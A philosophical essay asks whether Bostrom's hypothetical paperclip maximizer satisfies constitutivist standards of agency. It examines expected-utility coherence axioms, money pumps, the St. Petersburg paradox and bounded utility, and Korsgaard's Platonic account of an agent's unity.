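# Does a Paperclip Maximizer Meet the Standards of Agency?

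## The paperclip maximizer and the idea of a constitutive standard

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined, highly intelligent machine whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make the number of paperclips as large as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listed it beside a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever. His point was that an artificial mind need not care about anything people care about. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the example to discuss danger, but it also bears on an older question in moral philosophy. Some philosophers hold that anything that acts, rather than just moves, is subject to certain standards simply because it is an agent. The proposed standards include having coherent preferences, understanding what one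 is doing, and acting on principles that every agent could act on. If those philosophers are right, the paperclip maximizer is subject to the same standards, provided that it is an agent.

### The machine

The verdict depends on what exactly the machine is like. Start with its utility function, the rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Here the number depends on one feature of the outcome, how many paperclips it contains, and rises with it. Write n(o) for the number of paperclips in outcome o. Then U(o) = f(n(o)), where f is any strictly increasing function; in the simplest version U(o) is just the count. For each action a that is open to it, the machine assigns a probability P(o | a) to every outcome o that might follow, and computes the action's expected utility:

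EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest score, or any of the top ones if several tie. Suppose one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another yields either 220 or none, with equal chances. If utility is the plain count, the plans score 100 and 110, and the machine gambles. If utility is the square root of the count, they score 10 and about 7.4, and it takes the sure thing. Both machines are paperclip maximizers. They differ in their attitude to risk, and neither gives any weight to anything except paperclips. (The usual case for choosing by expected utility at all rests on a handful of axioms about rational preference.)

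In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reduces the machine's reasoning to two factual questions: how many paperclips would a given policy produce, and which policy would produce a lot of them? If aliens paid a person a fortune for every paperclip, that person would work on the same two questions and would not find them especially hard.

The machine also has accurate beliefs, in the sense that its probabilities fit its evidence, though it isn't omniscient. Its model of itself is accurate too, so it correctly represents its goal, how it makes choices, and what it would do if someone altered it. These stipulations rule out simple errors, such as mistaking staples for paperclips, which would make the machine fall short of many standards without teaching us much.

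Finally, the goal never changes. Much of this follows from the rest of the specification. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings. But Bostrom lists several exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt honoring its commitments as a new final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. A maximizer could face a similar offer that would produce enough paperclips to make the change worthwhile by its current goal. So the fixed goal has to be a stipulation too. The whole specification is an idealization, not a description of present AI systems.

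### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a paperclip maximizer is possible in principle. The thesis is that a mind of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost anything as its final goal. Bostrom allows for a few odd exceptions, which don't apply to a paperclip maximizer. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will soon lose its intelligence.

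Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, by which he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is roughly instrumental rationality, or choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. He deliberately doesn't state the thesis in terms of rationality, because some philosophers use that word in what he calls a "normatively thicker" sense. His example is a man Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons*, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because his thesis requires only that the man could still plan impeccably around this preference.

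He treats morality the same way. Perhaps there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them. Even so, Bostrom replies, an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality and lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. He even allows for highly intelligent systems so alien that nothing in them plays the part that beliefs and desires play in us. (The maximizer specified above isn't that alien. Its probabilities do the work of beliefs, and its utility function does the work of desires.)

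So a paperclip maximizer could exist and be extremely good at making paperclips, yet still fail a standard of agency. Bostrom phrases his thesis in terms of "possible agents", so a philosopher who denied that the maximizer was an agent would contradict the thesis as worded. But replacing "agents" with "systems" would preserve everything he cares about, since he worries about powerful systems whether or not they satisfy philosophers' norms.

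Yudkowsky distinguishes a stronger form of the thesis, on which an agent with a strange goal needs no special twist or blind spot to keep pursuing it. Failing a standard could matter to this form only if the failure made the machine less capable, for example if the maximizer could continue only because it wasn't intelligent enough to notice that paperclips are pointless. He also rejects definitions of "intelligent" that exclude the maximizer, because if it can enclose a star to harvest its energy, the label doesn't change what it will do. That seems right, but the ability to enclose a star doesn't settle whether the maximizer is an agent in the sense that moral philosophers care about.

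### Houses, chess and belief

Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, uses an example from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard to explain what she means by a constitutive standard, which is one that governs a thing "simply in virtue of its being the kind of thing that it is". A house should have a roof so that people can shelter in it. There is no further question of why people should be able to shelter in it, because sheltering people is what makes something a house. A house that lets the rain in is bad as a house, and Korsgaard reserves the word "defect" for this kind of badness. A house painted fluorescent purple may be ugly, but its builder can sensibly ask why he should care about that.

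Activities can also have constitutive standards. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) says that a type of activity constitutively aims at a goal if every instance of it aims at that goal, and if aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance. Chess, for example, constitutively aims at checkmate. He then adds a premise, which he calls Success, that an aim sets a standard of success for whatever has the aim, and so generates reasons. A chess player therefore has a reason to move the rook if doing so brings checkmate closer.

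Velleman (1996) argues in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that the reasons for sacrificing a pawn apply to bold and timid players alike, because a sacrifice is a move in chess and makes sense only in relation to the object of the game. They apply even to an adult who means to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old, since he has to keep playing in order to lose. But someone who starts pushing the pieces around aimlessly has quit the game, so the reasons no longer apply to him, and Velleman adds that ignoring them doesn't make him irrational.

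Belief is a closer parallel to agency than a game is, because people don't join it as they join a game. Assuming something for the sake of argument, imagining it and believing it all involve regarding it as true, but Velleman argues that they differ in purpose. We assume something to see what follows, imagine it for pleasure, for example, and believe it to get the truth right. The purpose need not be conscious; it can lie in the mental processes that form and revise beliefs. If he is right, evidence is a reason for anyone who has beliefs on the matter, whatever they want. Belief is the favourite model for a constitutive standard of agency, but philosophers disagree about its aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, some take the idea that belief aims at truth literally, others treat it as a norm that governs belief, and still others deny that belief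 aims at truth in any substantive sense.

### Why look for standards in agency

Constitutivism is the view that the norms of practical reason, perhaps including morality, follow from what it is to be an agent. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) holds that to be an agent is to be "autonomously efficacious", and that the principles governing action arise from autonomy and efficacy. Velleman thinks that action, like belief, has its own aim, which he identifies in later work as self-understanding. Michael Smith argues that agents are a kind whose members can be better or worse, and that an ideal member must have certain desires. Leffler (2019) explains Smith's view in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, using toasters as an example.

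What attracts them is a way out of an old bind. Katsafanas describes a man, Allen, who has every motive to murder his uncle: revenge, an inheritance, no conscience, and a plan that he thinks will work. If all reasons depend on what a person wants, Allen seems to have no reason to hold back. If reasons don't depend on what a person wants, someone has to explain where they get their authority and how they could ever move him. The constitutivist ties reasons to an aim, as chess does, but picks an aim that every agent has just by being one. Michael Garnett, reviewing Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, sets out her version: anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, and we have no choice but to act. In Silverstein's words, the hope is for norms "that cannot be shrugged off on the basis of ignorance or indifference". (Whether one could shrug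 off being an agent is a further question, and critics have pressed it.)

The paperclip maximizer is the extreme version of Allen. Allen presumably fears prison and enjoys his dinner, and a clever moralist might be able to base an argument on those attitudes. The machine has only one desire, no false beliefs to correct, and full information about itself. If a norm bound even this machine, there would be good reason to think it bound everyone.

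### The possible verdicts

The maximizer may not be an agent, may be a defective agent, or may meet the standard of agency. Each of these conclusions requires a different kind of argument.

To show that the paperclip maximizer isn't an agent, one has to show that nothing counts as an agent unless it meets the standard. Pursuing a goal, as the machine obviously does, doesn't prove that it is an agent. Velleman describes a hand that shoots out to catch a falling glass before its owner has fully taken in that the glass is falling. The movement has a goal, but he denies that it is a full-blooded action. Aristotle held that an eye that can't see is an eye in name only, which means that there are no bad eyes. If agency works the same way, anyone who denies that the maximizer is an agent can't also fault it by the standards of agency. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Silverstein quotes, called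 such a dismissal "xenophobia, not criticism".

To call the paperclip maximizer a defective agent, a critic has to distinguish what makes something an agent from what makes it a good one. For Katsafanas, an agent must have the constitutive aim but can fail to achieve it, just as a player who never gets to checkmate has still been playing chess. Korsgaard treats action as a matter of degree, so an action that does less to unify its agent is less of an action. Silverstein objects that, on this view, the worse an action is, the less it belongs to the kind of thing the standard governs, which weakens the criticism. On either account, the critic has to show that the maximizer is already committed to the standard it fails to meet, which is hard when its only obvious aim is to make paperclips.

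If the paperclip maximizer meets every standard of agency, a constitutivist has no grounds for calling it defective as an agent.

The machine could also be an agent that has nothing for the standard to apply to. On Velleman's account, someone who has never asked whether the number of stars is even isn't ignoring the reasons for belief on that topic. She just isn't trying to form a belief about it, though she has beliefs about other things. Similarly, a machine with only one final goal neither follows nor breaks a rule for settling conflicts between final goals, because it has no such conflicts. This is easily mistaken for success, because a machine without conflicts looks just like one that has resolved them all.

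### Formal and substantive standards

A formal standard concerns how an agent's goals, beliefs and actions fit together, without specifying which goals are right. An example is the principle that one should take the known and necessary means to one's ends. A substantive standard does specify a goal. According to Katsafanas, Smith has tentatively proposed that rationality requires people to want, for its own sake, that there be as much happiness as possible. The maximizer fails this standard by definition, so the dispute is over whether it is a standard of agency. With formal standards, the difficulty is determining whether the maximizer falls short, since hardly anyone doubts that agents should take the means to their ends.

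Velleman uses "formal" and "substantive" a little differently. In his usage, the formal object of a game is winning, and the formal object of a hunt is the quarry. A new player who is told only to win, and not what counts as winning, has no game to play. He concludes that practical reasoning also needs an aim with more content than "do what is rational". Self-understanding has that content, so it is substantive in his sense. It is still formal in the sense used here, because it concerns the fit between what agents do and what they believe about themselves, and it leaves their other goals open.

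Many of these arguments depend on how much is built into the definition of "agent." Katsafanas compares driving. If driving is defined as operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws, then every driver has reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition already includes obeying the law. The definition is also false, since people often drive with no intention of obeying the law. Leffler calls this the problem of substantive assumptions. A richer starting account of agency is easier to reject, while a thinner one can explain less. If the definition includes concern for others, the paperclip maximizer obviously fails to be an agent, and no argument is needed to show it. If agency requires only goal-directed movement, the maximizer easily qualifies, but the argument must then derive a norm from almost nothing. This makes it tempting to start with a thin account and switch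 to a richer one without saying so, which Katsafanas thinks Velleman and Korsgaard both do.

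## Coherence of preferences

Decision theorists usually test whether preferences are coherent using four axioms, which derive from work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as an expected utility maximizer would. The paperclip maximizer is an expected utility maximizer by definition, and some versions of it satisfy the axioms easily. But a version that values every extra paperclip equally has difficulty satisfying them, for a reason that isn't specific to paperclips.

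### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms govern preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each possible outcome a probability, and a sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. In the form that Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives them, they apply to any gambles X, Y and Z:

- *Completeness.* The agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent between them.
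- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, so long as it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it would give up Y for a gamble between X and Z that made X likely enough, and would keep Y if the gamble made Z likely enough.

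The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility under u is at least as high as Y's.

The paperclip maximizer gives every gamble a numerical score and prefers gambles with higher scores. Its preferences are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and they are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same chance of Z shrinks the gap between their scores but doesn't reverse it. Continuity holds because, if Y's score lies between those of Z and X, a gamble between X and Z will match Y's score at some point as the chance of X rises from 0 to 1.

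The other half starts from the preferences and constructs the utility function. Suppose the worst outcome is no paperclips, with a utility of 0, and the best is 200, with a utility of 1. The utility of 100 clips is then the chance of getting 200 (and otherwise none) that the agent likes exactly as much as a sure 100. If that chance is 50%, then 100 clips have a utility of 0.5, and the agent values clips linearly, at least at these three points. The square-root machine from the previous section would need a chance of about 71%. Utility in this sense describes how an agent gambles, and it needn't measure how pleased the agent is or how good the outcome is.

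### A money pump

The traditional argument that violating an axiom harms an agent is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

Imagine an agent that wants paperclips but also cares about the colour of its paperclip-making machine. It prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red, and each of these preferences is strong enough that it would give up a clip to satisfy it. The three machines are equally productive. The agent starts with the red machine and 100 clips. A dealer offers it the blue machine for the red one plus one clip, then the green for the blue plus one clip, then the red for the green plus one clip. The agent accepts each time, and ends up with the machine it started with and 97 clips. After 33 rounds it has one clip left. (The dealer melts the clips. The paperclip maximizer counts clips wherever they are,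 so a clip that merely changed hands would be no loss to it.)

An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this pump. It can predict that taking the green machine would lead it to buy back the red one, so it stops at blue, having paid one clip for a machine it prefers. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes another scheme that catches agents with foresight. In the paperclip version, the dealer first offers to go away for one clip. If the agent refuses, the dealer will offer green for red at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, blue for red. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take blue. The middle offer is therefore a choice between green and blue, and it would take green. That makes the first offer a choice between green and the red machine minus a clip, and it prefers the latter. So it pays the clip, although it could have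 kept both the red machine and the clip by refusing all three offers.

Neither scheme works on the paperclip maximizer. A machine's colour doesn't affect the number of clips, so the maximizer won't give up a clip to change it. If the blue machine were more productive, the maximizer might pay to get it, but it would never then pay to go back to red. It accepts a trade only if its expected utility goes up after the payment, so a series of trades can't leave it with less expected utility than it started with. It can't have cyclic preferences, because the red machine's expected utility would have to be higher than itself.

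### Why the axioms can't object to paperclips

The axioms don't restrict what the outcomes contain. If we take a coherent set of preferences about paperclips and replace "paperclips" with "staples" or "human happiness", the new preferences are coherent too. Tarsney (2025) makes the same point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* when he assumes that his agents maximize expected utility. This assumption is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so it concerns instrumental rationality and doesn't limit final goals. Bostrom's agent that counts grains of sand satisfies the axioms, and so would Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants only that others suffer.

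A judgment about goals might enter when we decide which outcomes count as different. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales (2025) describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. These trades look like a money pump, but the agent may prefer a banana to an apple at the time of the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. In that case its preferences contain no cycle, and it got what it wanted each time. If outcomes can differ in any detail, every possible course of behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the axioms rule out no behaviour.

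Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, since someone has to decide which differences it is rational to care about. A critic of the maximizer could try to use this by insisting that rationality requires indifference to one paperclip more or less, which would make the maximizer's preferences defective. But the critic would then be assuming that the goal is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to show, rather than deriving it from the axioms.

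### A gamble without a fair price

The standard form of the theorem covers gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and every version of the paperclip maximizer is coherent over these. When a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, coherence depends on the shape of the utility function.

Suppose utility is simply the number of clips, with no upper limit. A dealer sells a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, a famous puzzle in probability theory. He tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this first happens on toss n, the ticket pays 2ⁿ clips. The chance of that is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of clips is

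(½ · 2) + (¼ · 4) + (⅛ · 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. A version of the game that pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by toss N has an expected value of exactly N clips. The full game is always at least as good and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than N, whatever N is. The machine would therefore give up any sure number of clips for a ticket. It would pay a trillion, although half of all tickets pay two clips and only about one in 550 billion pays more than a trillion.

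Then the coin lands heads on the fourth toss, and the ticket pays 16 clips. The machine would give back those clips and 1,000 more for a fresh ticket, though the new ticket has a 1 in 512 chance of paying more than that. It would also trade any other payout for a fresh ticket, because every payout is finite and it values a fresh ticket above any finite number of clips.

So far this might be no worse than an extreme taste for risk. The incoherence appears because the machine can foresee all this. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an example, restated here in paperclips. The machine holds ticket A. A dealer is about to visit and announce what A has won. He will then offer to exchange it, for a fee of 100 clips, for ticket B, an unplayed ticket for a separate game. The machine can keep the dealer away for 50 clips. It knows that if he comes, it will make the exchange whatever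 A has won, and end up with B minus 100 clips. Before anyone tosses a coin, A and B are equally good, so A minus 50 clips is better than B minus 100. The machine therefore pays the 50. But it could have let the dealer in, refused his offer, and kept A and all of its clips. Like the agent with the coloured machines, it has paid for something it could have had for free, and it has also paid to avoid information.

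Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle that extends one of the standard requirements on preference to infinite cases. If an agent would prefer X to Y whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it should prefer X to Y before it knows the answer. The linear machine would prefer B to A after learning any result for A, and A to B after learning any result for B. It can't have both preferences before learning either result, so it violates the principle. Its formula for expected utility doesn't help. A ticket and the same ticket minus 1,000 clips both have infinite expected utility, so a machine that only compared expected utilities would be indifferent to losing the 1,000.

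An agent's preferences can conflict even if nobody can profit from the conflict, so the problem doesn't depend on whether the universe has room for enough paperclips for a dealer to honour such a ticket. A machine that was certain there wasn't enough room would never face the problem, because it would have a finite set of outcomes to consider. But that certainty is hard to justify for a machine whose probabilities are supposed to fit its evidence.

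### Putting a ceiling on utility

A utility function that grows more slowly helps with this ticket but doesn't solve the problem. The square-root machine would value the ticket at only about 5.8 clips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that the game, played for money, is worth four dollars if utility is the logarithm of the prize, as Daniel Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century. But neither function has a maximum, so a dealer can bring the problem back by offering bigger prizes. If the ticket pays 4ⁿ clips, the square root of the prize is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite again.

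What works is a ceiling. Let the utility of n clips be

u(n) = n / (n + k)

where k is a positive number. This starts at 0 and always rises as n rises, but never reaches 1. Set k to one million. A sure million clips then has a utility of 0.5. Three million have a utility of 0.75, so a 50% chance of three million, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 0.375. This machine takes the sure million. The linear machine takes the gamble, because half of three million is a million and a half.

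No gamble can now have infinite expected utility, because utility never exceeds 1. The original St. Petersburg ticket is worth about 19 clips to the new machine. If it won 16 clips, it might pay one or two more to exchange them for a new ticket, but if it won 32 it would keep them. Since it would no longer swap every possible prize for a new ticket, the dealer can't get it to pay him to stay away.

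This is still a paperclip maximizer, with an equally bizarre goal. The linear machine was incoherent because of how fast its utility grew, and a machine that valued human happiness linearly and without limit would have the same problem.

Because of the ceiling, though, a bounded machine with a trillion clips wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all, however many it stood to gain. It is unclear whether rationality demands such caution, and Russell and Isaacs themselves end up unsure. They cite a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem fine, yet no bounded utility function can represent them. They find similar cases about saving large numbers of people from harm even more compelling.

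They also point out that there are ways to avoid the problem without putting a ceiling on utility. Someone might consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, in the sense that they would prefer any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the certainty of the park. No single scale of ordinary numbers represents that preference, but it doesn't cause the problem with tickets. The paperclip maximizer still needs the ceiling, because its specification gives each outcome an ordinary number as its utility. If unlimited utility turned out to be rationally acceptable after all, the linear machine would be acceptable too.

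### Do agents have to be coherent?

The case for the axioms is weaker than their place in textbooks suggests. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences, named after the economist Maurice Allais, violate independence, because the two choices differ only in what happens in the 89% of cases where both options pay the same. Gustafsson argues that they are irrational, and he may be right, but the people who have them are plainly agents. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. So coherence of this kind is at most a mark of a good agent, and can't be what makes something an agent.

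Continuity is contested even as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who would never risk sudden death for a second candy bar, however small the risk, violates continuity. Such a person will pay a fixed amount to remove a vanishingly small danger, which may be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

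Thornley argues against completeness. He disputes a common claim in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to sure losses. He points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't mention losses. Money-pump arguments do involve losses, but they need further assumptions, which may be false.

Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might prefer neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. The alleged danger is that it will swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album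 to that either. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It then keeps the album, loses nothing, and never has to act against a preference.

Gustafsson considers a policy of this sort and objects that, once the egg at full value is gone, it is a sunk cost, so it is hard to see why taking the egg minus a dollar would be irrational. He grants that if rationality required such a policy, his argument for completeness would fail. That would also undermine his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger form of independence, which all rely on completeness. But Thornley needs only that an agent with gaps may follow the policy, not that it must, and nothing in the agent's preferences prevents it from doing so. This seems enough to show that incomplete preferences don't force an agent into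 a loss, though Gustafsson can still object that they allow one.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argued that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life and that decision theory should accommodate them. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, concluded that arguments like the one about the extra dollar needn't reveal any threat to rational choice.

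Whether advanced AI systems will in fact be coherent is a separate question. *Why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to bind themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Thornley replied that the post considers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted one that ignores later trades. Bales is sceptical for more practical reasons. He argues that being exploitable does a system no harm if nobody exploits it, that a system with perfectly coherent preferences can still fall for a fraud, and that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, without obviously suffering for it. He thinks the pressure to avoid losses may push AI systems towards expected utility maximization without taking them all the way.

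These criticisms have had a mixed reception. Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses will turn capable systems into expected utility maximizers, but still assumes expected utility maximization as a standard model of instrumental rationality. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as a coherence theorem and uses the trading cycle to explain why one might expect agents to maximize utility, though it concedes that this picture assumes unlimited computing power. The title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) implies that designers should want incompleteness.

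This dispute matters less for the paperclip maximizer than one might expect. The maximizer has no preferential gaps, since it assigns a number to every outcome. If rationality requires coherence, the version with a ceiling meets the requirement. If rationality doesn't require it, that version is coherent without needing to be, and the linear version's lack of coherence may not be a defect.

### Consistency and the Kantian demand

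For Kantians, a coherent agent must do more than satisfy the axioms. It must be able to endorse its principle of action as its own and to will that everyone act on it. The thicker sense of "rationality" that Bostrom set aside requires the goal itself to be reasonable. These demands concern the goal or the agent's relation to it, whereas the axioms only constrain how preferences relate to one another. A machine could therefore satisfy the axioms without having any attitude to its goal beyond pursuing it.

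The axioms also apply to preferences at a single time, so they don't require the agent to keep the same goal, or to revise it by the kind of coherence reasoning that Steve Petersen thinks could extend to final goals. A machine that wanted only paperclips on Monday and only staples on Tuesday could satisfy all four axioms on both days.

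## Unity of the agent

Korsgaard builds her theory of action on the idea that an agent must be unified, both at any given moment and over time. On this view, a machine that wants paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday can seem like two agents taking turns with one body. Following Plato, she also ranks a person ruled by a single desire as the least unified of all, which seems to count against the agency of a machine that has only one desire.

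### Acting as a whole

If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has attacked Athens only if the Spartan was a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers, so that the attack resulted from the city's procedures for making decisions. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, uses this case to explain the difference between what a person does and what merely goes on inside her. An action comes from the person as a whole, not from some force at work in her.

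Korsgaard contrasts two pictures of how this might happen. In the Combat Model, which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are independent forces that fight for control. She objects that this makes the person a bystander, overcome by passion when she acts badly and by reason when she acts well. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, the parts of the soul have different jobs, like the offices of a state. An inclination proposes something pleasant and a way to get it, and reason decides whether to act on the proposal. The decision is the person's own because her constitution, the arrangement that assigns each part its job, makes reason responsible for deciding. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard stresses that the person identifies with this whole arrangement and not with her reason alone.

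In Plato's *Republic*, a man is just when each part of his soul does only its own work, and he unifies these parts before he acts. This seems to imply that an unjust man cannot act at all. When a city falls into civil war, its factions do various things but the city as a whole does nothing, and the same should be true of a soul at war with itself. Wrongdoing would then never be something a person did, so nobody could ever do wrong.

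Korsgaard sees the difficulty and answers it by comparing action to building a house. Building a bad house is the same activity as building a good one, done badly, because even the shoddiest builder can only try to build a house by trying to build a good one. She thinks bad action is likewise the same activity as good action, done badly.

*Agency and Responsibility*, an essay on her theory, argues that this is hard to believe. It would mean that a businessman who embezzles a pension fund is trying and failing to do what morality requires. Kantians usually judge people by what they intend, so they would have to give him some credit for the attempt. The objection is even stronger for the paperclip maximizer. One can always suspect the embezzler of having a buried conscience, but the machine's model of itself is accurate and contains only one final aim, paperclips. If the machine were also trying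 to conform to some higher principle, something in how it works should reflect that, and nothing in its specification does.

### Plato's worst soul

If actions can be done more or less well, unity must come in degrees, and Plato provides a scale. He describes five kinds of city, each with a matching kind of soul, in order of decline, according to a summary in LibreTexts, an online library of textbooks. The best part rules in the aristocratic soul, which ranks highest. The next three are the timocratic soul, which loves honour, the oligarchic, which loves money, and the democratic, which loves freedom. The tyrannical soul ranks lowest.

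Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul is a student called Jeremy, who always acts on whichever desire is strongest at the time, so each desire keeps him from carrying out the one before. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop after seeing a title in the window, but before he finds the book he meets a friend, who takes him next door for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer comes and gets home in too much pain to study.

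The tyrant doesn't have evenings like this. Garnett describes him as pursuing a goal such as power with ruthless single-mindedness, yet he ranks below Jeremy. Plato's description of him suggests why. Erotic love lives inside the tyrannical man "in complete anarchy and lawlessness as a sole ruler", in the translation that VoegelinView quotes, and drives him to do anything that will feed it and the unruly mob of other desires around it. A city under a tyrant may seem to have a single will, but the other citizens still want other things. In the same way, the man still has other desires besides the one that rules him.

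Korsgaard makes a similar point with Kant's political philosophy. Suppose a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight of them want to decide things by majority vote, and two want to put Solomon in charge. If the ninety-eight get their way, the result is a tyranny of the majority, since the group disagrees about whether the majority should rule. It would also be tyranny if the two got their way. A people rules itself only under a constitution in which the law rules and no person or faction does. When one part merely rules another, the unity is only apparent, and Korsgaard calls it "a poor earthly substitute" for real unity. She says this applies to persons as much as to states.

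A Korsgaardian can therefore grant that the paperclip maximizer never wavers or works at cross purposes, and reply that its unity is that of an efficient dictatorship. One desire controls the whole machine. In a properly constituted agent, reason would decide whether that desire was worth acting on, but here it only works out how to satisfy it. Reason is also supposed to rule for the good of the whole, but this machine would destroy every part of itself, including the parts that do its thinking, if it expected that to result in more paperclips.

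The comparison works up to a point, but it is hard to say whom the dictator is oppressing. The tyrannical man's obsession frustrates his other appetites or uses them for its own ends, but the maximizer has no other appetites. Its circuits and factories don't want anything, so it can't neglect their interests by melting them down. This matters because, in Korsgaard's own example, autocracy is a tyranny because some people disagree. She says that if all hundred people had wanted Solomon, his rule would have been perfectly legitimate.

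She adds that unanimity wouldn't last, because new generations would arrive who had never agreed to anything. The maximizer constantly acquires new goals, such as mining more ore, but it acquires them because they serve the paperclip goal and drops them when they stop doing so. Its new goals are like generations born agreeing with Solomon, so they don't threaten its unanimity.

### Whether there is anything to unify

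One could go further and deny that the maximizer has any parts that need unifying. According to Korsgaard, self-consciousness divides a human being into parts. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell 2010) quotes a passage in which Korsgaard contrasts people with other animals. An animal's instincts shape how it sees its situation, so it nearly always knows what to do already. A person who feels an urge to run is aware of the urge, and that awareness gives her some distance from it. She then has to decide whether to run, and she unifies herself by deciding.

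If the maximizer resembles an animal here, a standard of unity has nothing to get hold of. The machine would be neither a tyrant nor a just soul, because it was never in pieces. But the resemblance is imperfect. The maximizer knows what its goal is and knows that the goal explains its choices, so it has the kind of awareness that Korsgaard thinks does the splitting. What it lacks is any tendency to turn the goal's proposals down. (Whether a mind like this can seriously question its goal is a separate issue.)

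The maximizer also has parts in a more ordinary sense. Suppose it runs two factories and has one tonne of steel to allocate. Factory A could make 900,000 clips from the steel and factory B a million. Each factory's planning program requests the steel, and the machine compares the two outputs and gives it to B. The programs made proposals and a rule that covers all such cases decided between them, so this was not a fight won by the stronger desire. If A's program started to hoard steel for its own sake, it would be meddling in work that wasn't its own, which is Plato's definition of injustice, and the machine would repair the program. Described this way, the maximizer has a constitution that is more orderly than most people's.

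Korsgaard would have to answer that "take the action with the highest expected paperclip utility" is a desire that happens to have taken over the decision procedure, not a principle in her sense. Garnett challenges this distinction by asking how identifying with a principle of choice differs from identifying with a general, higher-order desire about which desires to act on. Korsgaard might reply that anyone who reflects long enough will come to see such a desire as one more force at work in them. But a person can also step back from their commitment to a principle and wonder whether it, too, just happened to them. Garnett suspects that in practice people stop reflecting when they have to get on with things, and then act on whatever they identify with at that point, whether it is a principle or a desire.

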